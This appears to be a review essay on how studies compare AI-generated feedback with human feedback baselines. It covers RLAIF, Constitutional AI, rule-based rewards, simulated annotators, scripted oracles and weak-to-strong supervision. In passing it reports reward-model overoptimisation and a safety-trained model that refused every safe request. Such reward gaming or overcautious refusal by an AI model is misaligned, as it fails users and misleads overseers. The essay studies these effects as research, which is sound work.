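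Lee and colleagues used a strong model to label data, with prompts tuned on human labels. For training a small model, these AI labels worked about as well as two existing human datasets and better than a third dataset. The researchers conclude that developers could use RLAIF in place of RLHF and do without human annotators, which is broader than this evidence supports. They also warn that AI feedback can pass on and amplify the labeller's biases. For fields such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating labels from experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard, but they did not compare AI labels with labels of that kind.

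### Constitutional AI changed several things at once

*Constitutional AI* had reported an advantage for AI feedback a year earlier, but Lee and colleagues point out that it did not directly compare AI feedback with human feedback. The study trained its reward model on both human and AI labels, and combined this with a separate method in which a model revises its own answers.

Bai and colleagues began training with about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle and rewrote it. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then revised its answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the revised answers. After that, they applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained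 on about 183,000 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,000 human labels for helpfulness.

The human-feedback baseline started reinforcement learning from the pretrained model, without first learning to imitate revised answers. The final comparison therefore combines the effect of the AI labels with the effect of the AI-feedback model's better starting point. In crowd workers' ratings, the model trained on revisions was still more harmful than the baseline, and it became less harmful than the baseline only after reinforcement learning with AI labels. Revision alone therefore does not explain the result, but training with AI labels might have achieved less if it had started from the pretrained model too.

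The workers also changed, with Upwork and Mechanical Turk supplying most of the old labels and another company, Surge AI, supplying the judges for the new models. These judges followed the new instruction on evasive answers described earlier. Under this standard, the human-feedback model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. It became steadily less harmful on an automatic score that predicts how harmful crowd workers would find a conversation, which is closer to the standard behind its labels.

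The AI labels were not clearly more accurate than the human ones. The researchers tested both on 438 comparisons they had written, including some in which an evasive answer was the wrong choice. Their largest AI labeller, with 52 billion parameters, was almost as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and they expected larger models to match it. The AI labels' main advantage may have been that they followed the new goal. Asking crowd workers to relabel some of the pairs under the new instructions would have tested this.

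### Rule-based rewards and a purpose-built human baseline

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, avoided the problem of old instructions by collecting new human labels. At OpenAI, they wanted a chatbot that refuses unsafe requests politely but still answers safe requests that only sound dangerous. Few human baselines have had as much preparation as theirs. The annotators knew the company's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, an annotator sampled four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The researchers audited samples of the labels every week.

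On the AI side, the researchers broke the same kind of policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". An AI grader estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and training added it to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

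Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the answer, and $w_i$ is the weight of $\phi_i$. Most $\phi_i$ are the grader's estimates for individual statements, but some combine several estimates into a broader category, such as "ideal answer".

The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had been told to collect varied answers, but not how often to include a bad refusal. As a result, only a third of the data on safe requests included a low-rated refusal. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one weaker answer for each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and used the repaired data for the baseline. Without this step, the comparison would have favoured AI feedback far more.

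Researchers on the team then graded answers from three models without knowing which model had written each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, $2ab/(a+b)$:

| Safety training | Answers with no disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

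In the main result, the model trained with AI labels scored 97.1 and the human baseline scored 91.7. But a model with no safety training also beat the human baseline, which suggests a problem with the measure. The published margins of error suggest that the safety score covers all 353 test prompts, 283 of which were safe requests. A model can hardly fail on safety when the request is safe, so including these prompts would make failures look much rarer.

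If all the disallowed content came in answers to the 70 unsafe requests, the model with rule-based rewards produced it for about 14% of them, and the model without safety training for about 32%. If F1 were then calculated using safety scores for unsafe requests only, it would be about 91 for rule-based rewards, 92 for human labels and 80 for no safety training. Rule-based rewards would no longer lead human labels, although these figures are rough because there were so few unsafe requests.

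Larger tests on public prompts gave similar results. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 96.0% of answers from the model trained with rule-based rewards had no disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the human baseline. On XSTest, which contains safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the rule-based model answered 99.5% and the human baseline 95.5%. Combining these scores in the same way gives an F1 of 97.7 for rule-based rewards and 97.6 for human labels. The human baseline gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more safe questions, so which model is better depends on which of these mistakes worries a developer more.

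Here too, the two methods differed in more than the source of feedback. The human labels were used to train a reward model, and safety data made up just 1% of its training comparisons. The AI grader scored each answer directly during training, so it could penalise a needless refusal as soon as one appeared. Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with a reward model, using the same AI labeller for both. Raters preferred the summariser trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Some of the benefit of rule-based rewards therefore probably comes from scoring answers directly.

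In another experiment, with smaller models, Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety labels. Needless refusals fell by 16 points and F1 rose from 85.7 to 93.9, almost the same as with rule-based rewards alone. To try to equalise the amount of human data, they also cut the human baseline to 518 answers, the number the researchers had labelled to tune the AI grader's prompts. This baseline's F1 was 81.5, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. However, the tuned grader can score any number of answers, while the baseline's reward model gets no safety data beyond the 518 labelled answers. The researchers call this comparison a rough estimate, partly because different people had labelled the two sets.

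OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says its method works "without extensive human data collection". This is accurate for safety labels, but the method still uses a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and experts in the policy wrote the rules and checked the grader. In effect, the study compares two ways of passing on the same researchers' intentions, through annotators or through an AI grader.

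### What "expert annotations" means in a 2026 comparison

Studies still reuse old labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a process reward model trained without human labels is competitive with others trained on "expert annotations". A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, instead of only the final answer. Training one normally requires someone to find the first wrong step in thousands of solutions.

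The method trains a reward model to propose the error positions that a language model rates most plausible. In each solution, it marks every step before a proposed error with a plus and the error itself with a minus. The language model then assigns a probability to each mark. It scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones.

The researchers used existing labels rather than recruiting experts for their most closely matched human baseline. This baseline is a reward model trained on the same solutions with labels from PRM800K, a public dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had created at OpenAI three years earlier. The dataset contains 800,000 labels, which mark the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes the people who supplied the labels as "human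 data-labelers". Their labels may well be good, but "expert" suggests a baseline of specialists, which this experiment did not have.

Several of the other "supervised" models in the comparison were trained without any human step labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step automatically by testing whether solutions that continue from it reach the known correct answer. Beating or matching such a model is therefore little evidence about human feedback.

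In the main comparison, each reward model picked the best of eight solutions to problems from three mathematics benchmarks. The unsupervised model's choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average, and those of the matched human baseline 60.0%. All ten reward models in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, whatever labels they had learned from, although a perfect selector would have scored 69.1%. As with the summaries, the similar scores could mean either that the labels were equally good or that the test was insensitive to label quality.

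Finding the first wrong step is a more direct test of what a model learns from the labels. On ProcessBench, which tests this, the unsupervised model had F1 scores of 40 to 58 on four sets of problems, well above the 27 to 50 of the language model it learned from. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may still score below the best supervised models on this benchmark, but they argue that how well a reward model works in practice matters more.

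Their strongest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model against the human-label reward model, training collapsed within 50 rounds, a severe case of overoptimisation. Training against the unsupervised reward model continued to the end of the run without collapsing. With a smaller mathematics model, average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 47.3% with the unsupervised reward model and 45.8% with the human-label one, measured before training against the human-label model collapsed. But the two reward models had also learned in different ways, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating labels. The researchers say they have not fully explained the difference in robustness, so it is too early to blame the human labels.

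Earlier human feedback also influenced the unsupervised model's training data. When Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for PRM800K, they favoured ones that reached a wrong answer but were still rated highly by their best reward model, which had itself been trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues discarded the PRM800K labels but trained their model on the solutions. Whether this selection improved the model's performance is uncertain.

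*AutoPRM* (2024) built a new human baseline from labels on new solutions to mathematics and commonsense problems. Annotators could see the standard solution while they worked. They marked only the first significant error, and the researchers counted that step and every later one as incorrect. Seeing the correct solution makes errors easier to find, so these labels should be a harder test for AI feedback than labels from people working without one.

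## Language models that play the human annotator

In the training experiments described so far, the human baselines came from real people, even where the labels were old or followed different instructions. Other studies use simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to answer as a human annotator would. Simulated labels are cheap, and researchers can produce as many as they like. But if a study compares AI feedback with such a baseline, both sets of labels come from AI models.

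### How AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm so researchers could compare training methods without paying for new human labels each time. They first tried using a single GPT-4 prompt to label outputs. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its labels were much more consistent than those from a crowd of people.

The researchers built a pool of 13 simulated annotators to imitate the variety of a crowd, each a different combination of model and prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts varied in format and number of worked examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. The researchers also randomised the order of the two answers, because the models tended to favour whichever came first.

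For training, AlpacaFarm also flips 25% of the labels at random. It does this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which match the original label. By the earlier calculation for random flips, 10,000 of these labels are about as informative as 2,500 unflipped ones. AlpacaFarm does not flip labels when the pool judges finished models.

Human labels cost $300 per 1,000. Labels from the simulated pool cost $12 per 1,000 for judging and $6 per 1,000 for training, because half of the training labels are assigned at random at no cost.

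### The people who tested the simulator

The real annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty-four people took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors had agreed, and the researchers kept the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. However, they give the number of crowd workers as 13 in their discussion of limitations. Median pay was $21 an hour. Labelling 10,000 pairs for training cost $3,000, or one label per pair at $300 per 1,000 labels.

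The researchers later dropped a worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Guessing would give the same rate, so this worker was probably careless. Still, dropping people who disagree with GPT-4 makes the remaining workers' choices look more like those of a simulator that partly runs on GPT-4.

### Agreement, rankings and overoptimisation

Crowd workers often disagreed on this task, and the simulated pool did about as well as one of them. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. If the workers' errors were independent, these rates imply that the pool was right about 73% of the time, one worker about 74% and a majority of three about 83%.

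For the main test, Dubois and colleagues trained models with several methods on simulated labels and ranked them with simulated judges, then repeated the process with human labels and judges. All the models started from a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. A model's score was its win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

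That figure includes models that almost any judge would rank correctly, such as GPT-4, which won 70% of the time with human judges, and the original LLaMA 7B, which won 7%. The correlation was still high (0.94) among the models the researchers trained themselves, but there were only six of them.

The simulator also reproduced overoptimisation. When people supplied the labels, more training against the reward model first raised the win rate and then lowered it. The same happened with labels from the noisy pool, but with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that models could train safely for much longer.

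This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to produce overoptimisation. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. This made the simulator's labels noisier than human ones. A single label from the noisy pool differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

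### How the choice of "human" reverses the result

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge models that had learned from different labels. The first, second and fourth models in this table used the same reinforcement learning method:

| Source of preference labels | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the SFT starting point) | 44% |
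| AlpacaFarm's noisy pool | 43% |

A paper that used the noisy pool as its human baseline and the GPT-4 prompt as its AI feedback would report AI feedback ahead by seven points, 50% to 43%. With labels from real people as the baseline, AI feedback is behind by five points, 50% to 55%. The AI labels and the judges are the same in both comparisons, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from the choice of human baseline.

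With 805 test instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so the 12-point gap between real and simulated people is clear, but the five-point lead of human labels over GPT-4 labels is borderline. That lead may also come partly from shared tastes, because the same small pool of workers supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

Reinforcement learning on the simulator's noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the simulator judged the models, but human judges saw no improvement. Using only the simulator as a judge would have hidden this problem.

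Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more faithful simulators train worse models. But labels from real people also led to overoptimisation, and the model trained on them was the best in the table. The difference may arise because people mostly make mistakes on close pairs, while random flips reverse obvious choices just as often as close ones. If so, the simulator reproduced the overoptimisation caused by human noise but lost some of the information in human labels.

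### Why accurate rankings are not enough

As a rough model, suppose a trained model's win rate is the sum of an effect of the method, $a_m$, and an effect of the source of its labels, $b_s$:

$$W(m,s) = a_m + b_s$$

When researchers compare two methods using the same simulator, $b_s$ is the same for both and cancels out, so the ranking can be perfect even if the simulator's labels make every model much worse. Studies that compare human labels with AI labels keep the method fixed, so $a_m$ cancels out and the result depends entirely on $b_s$. For reinforcement learning in AlpacaFarm, $b_s$ was 12 points lower for the noisy pool than for people, a gap that rank correlation does not measure.

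Rankings also average over many labels, which can hide errors in individual labels. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers also prompted GPT-4o to play each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave.

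In one version, the simulated participant read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The four models' overall scores from simulated participants correlated with those from real people at 0.99 and 0.98, respectively. High correlations are easier to get with only four models, and the version based on the real conversations still put the top two in the wrong order.

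Individual choices matched much less often. The simulated participant picked the real person's favourite 40.1% of the time after reading the person's conversations and 32.3% after holding its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

Part of the explanation is a bias towards whichever model came first. When simulated participants held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Real people ranked the model in each position best in between 23% and 29% of trials. Because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, the bias affected all four models about equally and had little effect on the overall ranking. But it still made many individual labels wrong, and reward models learn from individual labels.

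In their conversations, real people raised subjects such as abortion and immigration, while the simulated people tended to raise standard policy debates, such as universal basic income. The simulated people also flattered the models and agreed with them far more than real people did. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly simple way of prompting GPT-4o, and that newer methods may do better.

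Some researchers already train on labels of this kind. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a dataset of about 110,000 preference labels from GPT-4o playing people in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues' results are a reason to check a sample of these labels with the people GPT-4o played, but they don't give the dataset's error rate, because its labels compare two answers rather than four conversations.

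### Imitating particular people and groups

Other recent tests also found that models predict individuals poorly. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, asked GPT-4o-mini to predict which of two property descriptions a home buyer would prefer. The prompt included some of the buyer's earlier choices and the reasons for them. The model was right 61.6% of the time on average and did better than chance for 79.2% of buyers. Yang considers this accuracy useful for early checks but too low to replace human evaluation.

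Some of the model's errors came from favouring longer descriptions. Others involved buyers who said the two descriptions made no difference but still had to choose. Nobody could predict those choices reliably, so the 61.6% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which buyers repeat their own choices.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that detailed personal data made a language model only slightly more accurate at predicting a person's answers. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies. Accuracy, measured by how close the two answers were on the response scale, averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 with no personal data and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged only 0.20. The twins'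 answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

Scores like 0.748 can look impressive because many people give similar answers, so a model can do well by guessing the typical one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that, on personality questionnaires, a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated respondents came closer to the overall spread of survey answers but remained limited at predicting individuals.

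Models do better at estimating group averages, where they can be more accurate than a small human sample. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. The reference labels were the average judgements of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average judgement of three to five women. The earlier trade-off between noise and bias applies here too, so a large enough human sample would still be more accurate than the model.

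Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with human annotators who had rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts. With no group in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Naming a group sometimes made the match worse. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 points more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

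In both cases, the instruction moved the models' ratings further from those of the group they were meant to represent. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, because naming a group brought the ratings of earlier versions of the same models closer to those of every group on average.

Tests based on agreement can miss this kind of failure. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a variant of the alternative annotator test, a model that ignored the smaller of two groups of annotators could pass, while one that faithfully followed that group rarely did.

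### One model family in every role

The results become circular when models from one family simulate the human annotators, provide the AI feedback and judge the outcome. These models probably make similar mistakes, so the AI feedback closely matches the simulated human labels, and the judge favors the same outputs that both sets of labels favor. Even a perfect score would show only that the outputs of models in that family agree with one another.

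All 13 of AlpacaFarm's simulated judges used OpenAI models, and Dubois and colleagues found that simulated judges preferred answers from their own model. Against answers from Davinci003, GPT-4 had a win rate of 79% with the simulated judges and 70% with people. The SFT starting point had a win rate of 36.7% with the simulated judges and 44.3% with people. Davinci003 also powered four of the judges, so self-preference may have contributed to both gaps.

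Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models that learned from the same source. They trained copies of a small model on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models judge the results. Their score for each trained model is:

$$\frac{WR_{\text{own}} - \overline{WR}}{\overline{WR}}$$

$WR_{\text{own}}$ is a model's win rate according to the judge that supplied its training data, and $\overline{WR}$ is the average of its win rates from both judges. The final score is the average over the two trained models. If a model's average win rate is 50%, a score of 10% means that the judge that supplied its training data gives it 55% and the other judge gives it 45%.

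| Relationship or training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the model that wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Judge is another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Judge is from an older series in the same family | 2.8% |
| Judge supplied preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to AI feedback, because the related model chose between answers instead of writing them. At an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means a gap of about five points between the two judges. That is as large as the difference between human and GPT-4 labels in AlpacaFarm, so the choice of judge could decide a close comparison. But the size of the effect depends on the models, and with GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 as judges, the score for copying answers was close to zero.

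The judges could not reliably recognise answers from models they had helped to train. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the score in one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not remove this bias.

Using different model families for the three roles reduces the problem, but models from different companies can still share biases, such as a preference for long answers. Having people judge a sample of the results is a stronger check. The AlpacaFarm comparison of label sources is informative because people judged every model in it.

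### What simulation is good for

Simulation lets academic groups run experiments that most could not otherwise afford. At AlpacaFarm's prices, 10,000 training labels cost $60 instead of $3,000, and judging a model on 805 instructions costs about $10 instead of $242. A team can test dozens of settings and pay for human labels only for the most promising ones. Other teams can also repeat an experiment with the same prompts, whereas a crowd of human annotators changes over time. An exact repeat still requires access to the same models. Li and colleagues had to use a newer judge in one experiment because Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn.

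Dubois and colleagues intended AlpacaFarm for developing methods, not for training good models on simulated data. They expected developers to retrain with human feedback before releasing a model. Some settings did not carry over to human feedback. For example, the penalty that keeps a model close to its SFT version had to be ten times stronger with human labels than with simulated ones.

AlpacaFarm also relies on the model that plays the human being much more capable than the models being trained. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most advanced models have no more capable model to use.

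## Reward functions and weaker models that stand in for people

Researchers also use two stand-ins for people that do not require a more capable model. In games and simulated robot tasks, a program can answer preference questions by looking up a known reward. In research on supervising very capable AI, a weaker model can stand in for the person. A program that uses the known reward makes fewer mistakes than people, while a weaker model makes different mistakes, so the two distort comparisons in different ways.

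### A program that knows the reward

The designers of a simulated task write a reward function, which gives the agent points at each moment, such as when it moves forwards. To label a pair of video clips, a program adds up the points in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Researchers call such a program an oracle or a scripted teacher. Its labels are correct by definition if researchers also use the same reward function to score the finished agent.

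*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared feedback from an oracle with feedback from people. For most tasks, the people were contractors who read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers collected 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A reward model learned from the labels, and the agent trained on the model's scores without access to the true reward.

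On the robot tasks, human labels were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as the oracle's. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer oracle labels. By the earlier formula for random flips, labels with a 15% random error rate each provide about half as much information as error-free ones, so ordinary carelessness could explain even the larger gaps. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that contractors disagreed with one another, and that their uneven pace concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

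An oracle is the most accurate labeller possible, but it is not always the most useful. In two cases, agents learned more from people's feedback than from the reward function. On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The reward function also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent learned more from this than from the game's score.

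The evidence about people is limited because each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle's results are averages of three or five, and one author supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. The researchers removed a penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the reward functions because people cannot see torque in a video. With the penalty, the oracle would have judged clips partly on information that people lacked.

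Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 of their own labels and less than an hour of training. They had no reward function for backflips, so no program could have supplied the labels. Because oracles need a reward function, they are available only for tasks where developers could do without human feedback.

### Adding human mistakes to the oracle

Many later studies kept the oracle and left out the people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called perfect teachers unrealistic and designed a benchmark with flawed ones. Their basic teacher chooses between clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$ with this probability:

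$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^0_t\right)}$$

Here $r^1_t$ and $r^0_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of each clip, and $H$ is the number of steps. The value of $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher follows the reward: at zero it guesses, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes an oracle. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of a clip counts for more than the beginning. The benchmark has six teachers:

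| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with odds that favour the clip with more reward ($\beta = 1$) |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong label 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip has enough reward |
| Equal | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | Gives a step ten places before the end about 35% of the last step's weight ($\gamma = 0.9$) |

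The researchers tested two learning methods on walking and object-handling tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skip pairs or declare ties. On a hard walking task, those teachers even worked better than the oracle, whose labels are perfect. But both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, whose labels can be wrong, so success with an oracle is weak evidence that a method will work with people.

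These teachers still differ greatly from people. Each has a single flaw, whose size the researchers chose, and none has a systematic bias that many annotators might share, such as a preference for smooth movement. Later researchers still adopted them. *RIME* (2024), for example, uses the oracle, equal and mistake teachers.

### Robots that learn from vision-language models

A vision-language model can look at two images of a robot and pick the one closer to the goal. Researchers who train robots this way often say it saves human labour, but a program usually generates the "human" feedback in their comparisons.

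*RL-VLM-F* (2024) compares AI labels with labels from each benchmark's own reward function (the oracle), which should in theory set an upper limit on performance. AI labels did as well or better on six of seven tasks. They did better on one where a robot has to sweep a cube into a hole. The reward function for this task also gives points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary, and the researchers suspect those points misled the agent. The AI model was given only a written description of the goal. A person with the same description would probably have ignored the grasping too, so on this task the oracle's labels may have been worse than a human's. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also includes an oracle-trained method, but only as a reference. That method had an average success rate of 78.25% on four tasks.

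An AI method can also beat the oracle for reasons that have nothing to do with its labels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, report these average success rates on six simulated tasks:

| Method | Source of feedback | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Scripted oracle | 51.4% |
| RL-VLM-F | Vision-language model | 65.1% |
| SPEAR | Vision-language model, plus a starting reward function that it wrote | 88.9% |

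Better labels probably don't explain SPEAR's 37-point lead over an oracle. SPEAR also explores differently and chooses more carefully which pairs to ask about. In one drawer-opening experiment, changing only the choice of pairs raised the final success rate from 14.0% to 80.7% with the same simulated labeller. An effect that large could hide almost any difference in label quality. Wu and colleagues call scripted teachers unrealistic, but their comparison contains no human labels either.

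In some papers it is hard to tell whether people took part. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a vision-language model labels most pairs and people label the uncertain ones, which halves the number of human labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method in which an "oracle", defined as a human or an AI model, labels the uncertain pairs. The paper reports 50–80% fewer oracle labels.

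The 2026 paper does not mention recruiting annotators. One of its baselines used 25,000 labels, and the researchers averaged all results over five runs. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, labelling the data for one run of that baseline would take 21 to 35 hours, so a program probably supplied the labels.

In this method, a program standing in for people labels only the pairs on which the AI model is unsure. It labels those as accurately as any others, but people make more mistakes on close pairs. Vision-language models do too. When Wu and colleagues tested five of them on pairs of frames from the same recording, they were right 61.5% of the time for nearly identical frames and 99.7% for the most different ones. If real people answered the hard questions, the saving in labels might be smaller than 50–80%.

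An oracle therefore biases different claims in different directions. If its reward describes the task well, the oracle is harder to match than people are, so a paper that reports a tie probably understates the case for AI feedback. But a claim about how few human labels a method needs will be too optimistic. On Christiano's robot tasks, people sometimes had to give twice as many labels as the oracle to get the same result.

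### A reward model as the "gold" standard

Conversation and summarising have no reward function that a program can look up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where it had been trained on human labels. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

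The result was overoptimisation. When the language model wrote $n$ answers and the small reward model picked the best, the gold score rose and then fell along this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is gone by $d = 4$. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

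Fitting such curves takes far more judgements than most teams could buy from people, so a stand-in makes sense. But the gold model is more convenient than any real person. It always judges the same input the same way, and it resembles the small models in design and training, so they may share biases. If all of them score long answers too highly, for instance, true quality will peak earlier than the gold score. The choice of stand-in can also change the result. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with perfectly consistent labels, whereas AlpacaFarm's simulator produced it only with noisy ones.

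### A weak teacher for a strong student

Oracles and gold models are also unsuitable for studying supervision of AI that is more capable than people, where the difficulty is that nobody knows the right answers. Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, proposed a different stand-in in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a larger model takes the place of the more capable AI:

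1. Train the small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three models:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{fully supervised student} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

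Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 64.6% and the fully supervised student 80%. The student has recovered 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.23. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the fully supervised student. The score depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the fully supervised student had reached only 65%, the same 4.6-point gain would give a PGR of 0.92.

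Burns and colleagues had a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, they typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models by adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when it disagreed with the weaker model. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to ordinary human feedback, plain training on the weaker model's labels recovered only about 10%.

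They also listed ways in which their setup differs from people supervising a more capable AI. Future models will have read vast amounts of human writing and may find human errors easy to imitate, while today's large models have had little practice at imitating small ones. People and small models may also make different types of error. The student's training text already contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, which could make the ability easy to draw out, but no such text exists for abilities that people lack. Easier imitation of human errors and the lack of examples would both make the real problem harder than the experiment.

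The type of error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of pairs. If its mistakes are random, the correct label is still the more common one for any kind of pair, so with enough examples a good student can learn the right rule and reach a PGR near 1. If the teacher instead always picks the longer answer, and this happens to be right 60% of the time, a student that learns this rule will also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

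Human supervisors can also do things that a small model can't, such as look things up, run tests, consult a colleague or admit that they don't know. A weak model's PGR, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove how well people would do. One can usually tell which side of a comparison benefits from the use of an oracle, but with a weak model even the direction of the error is uncertain.

### Weak models as judges of debates

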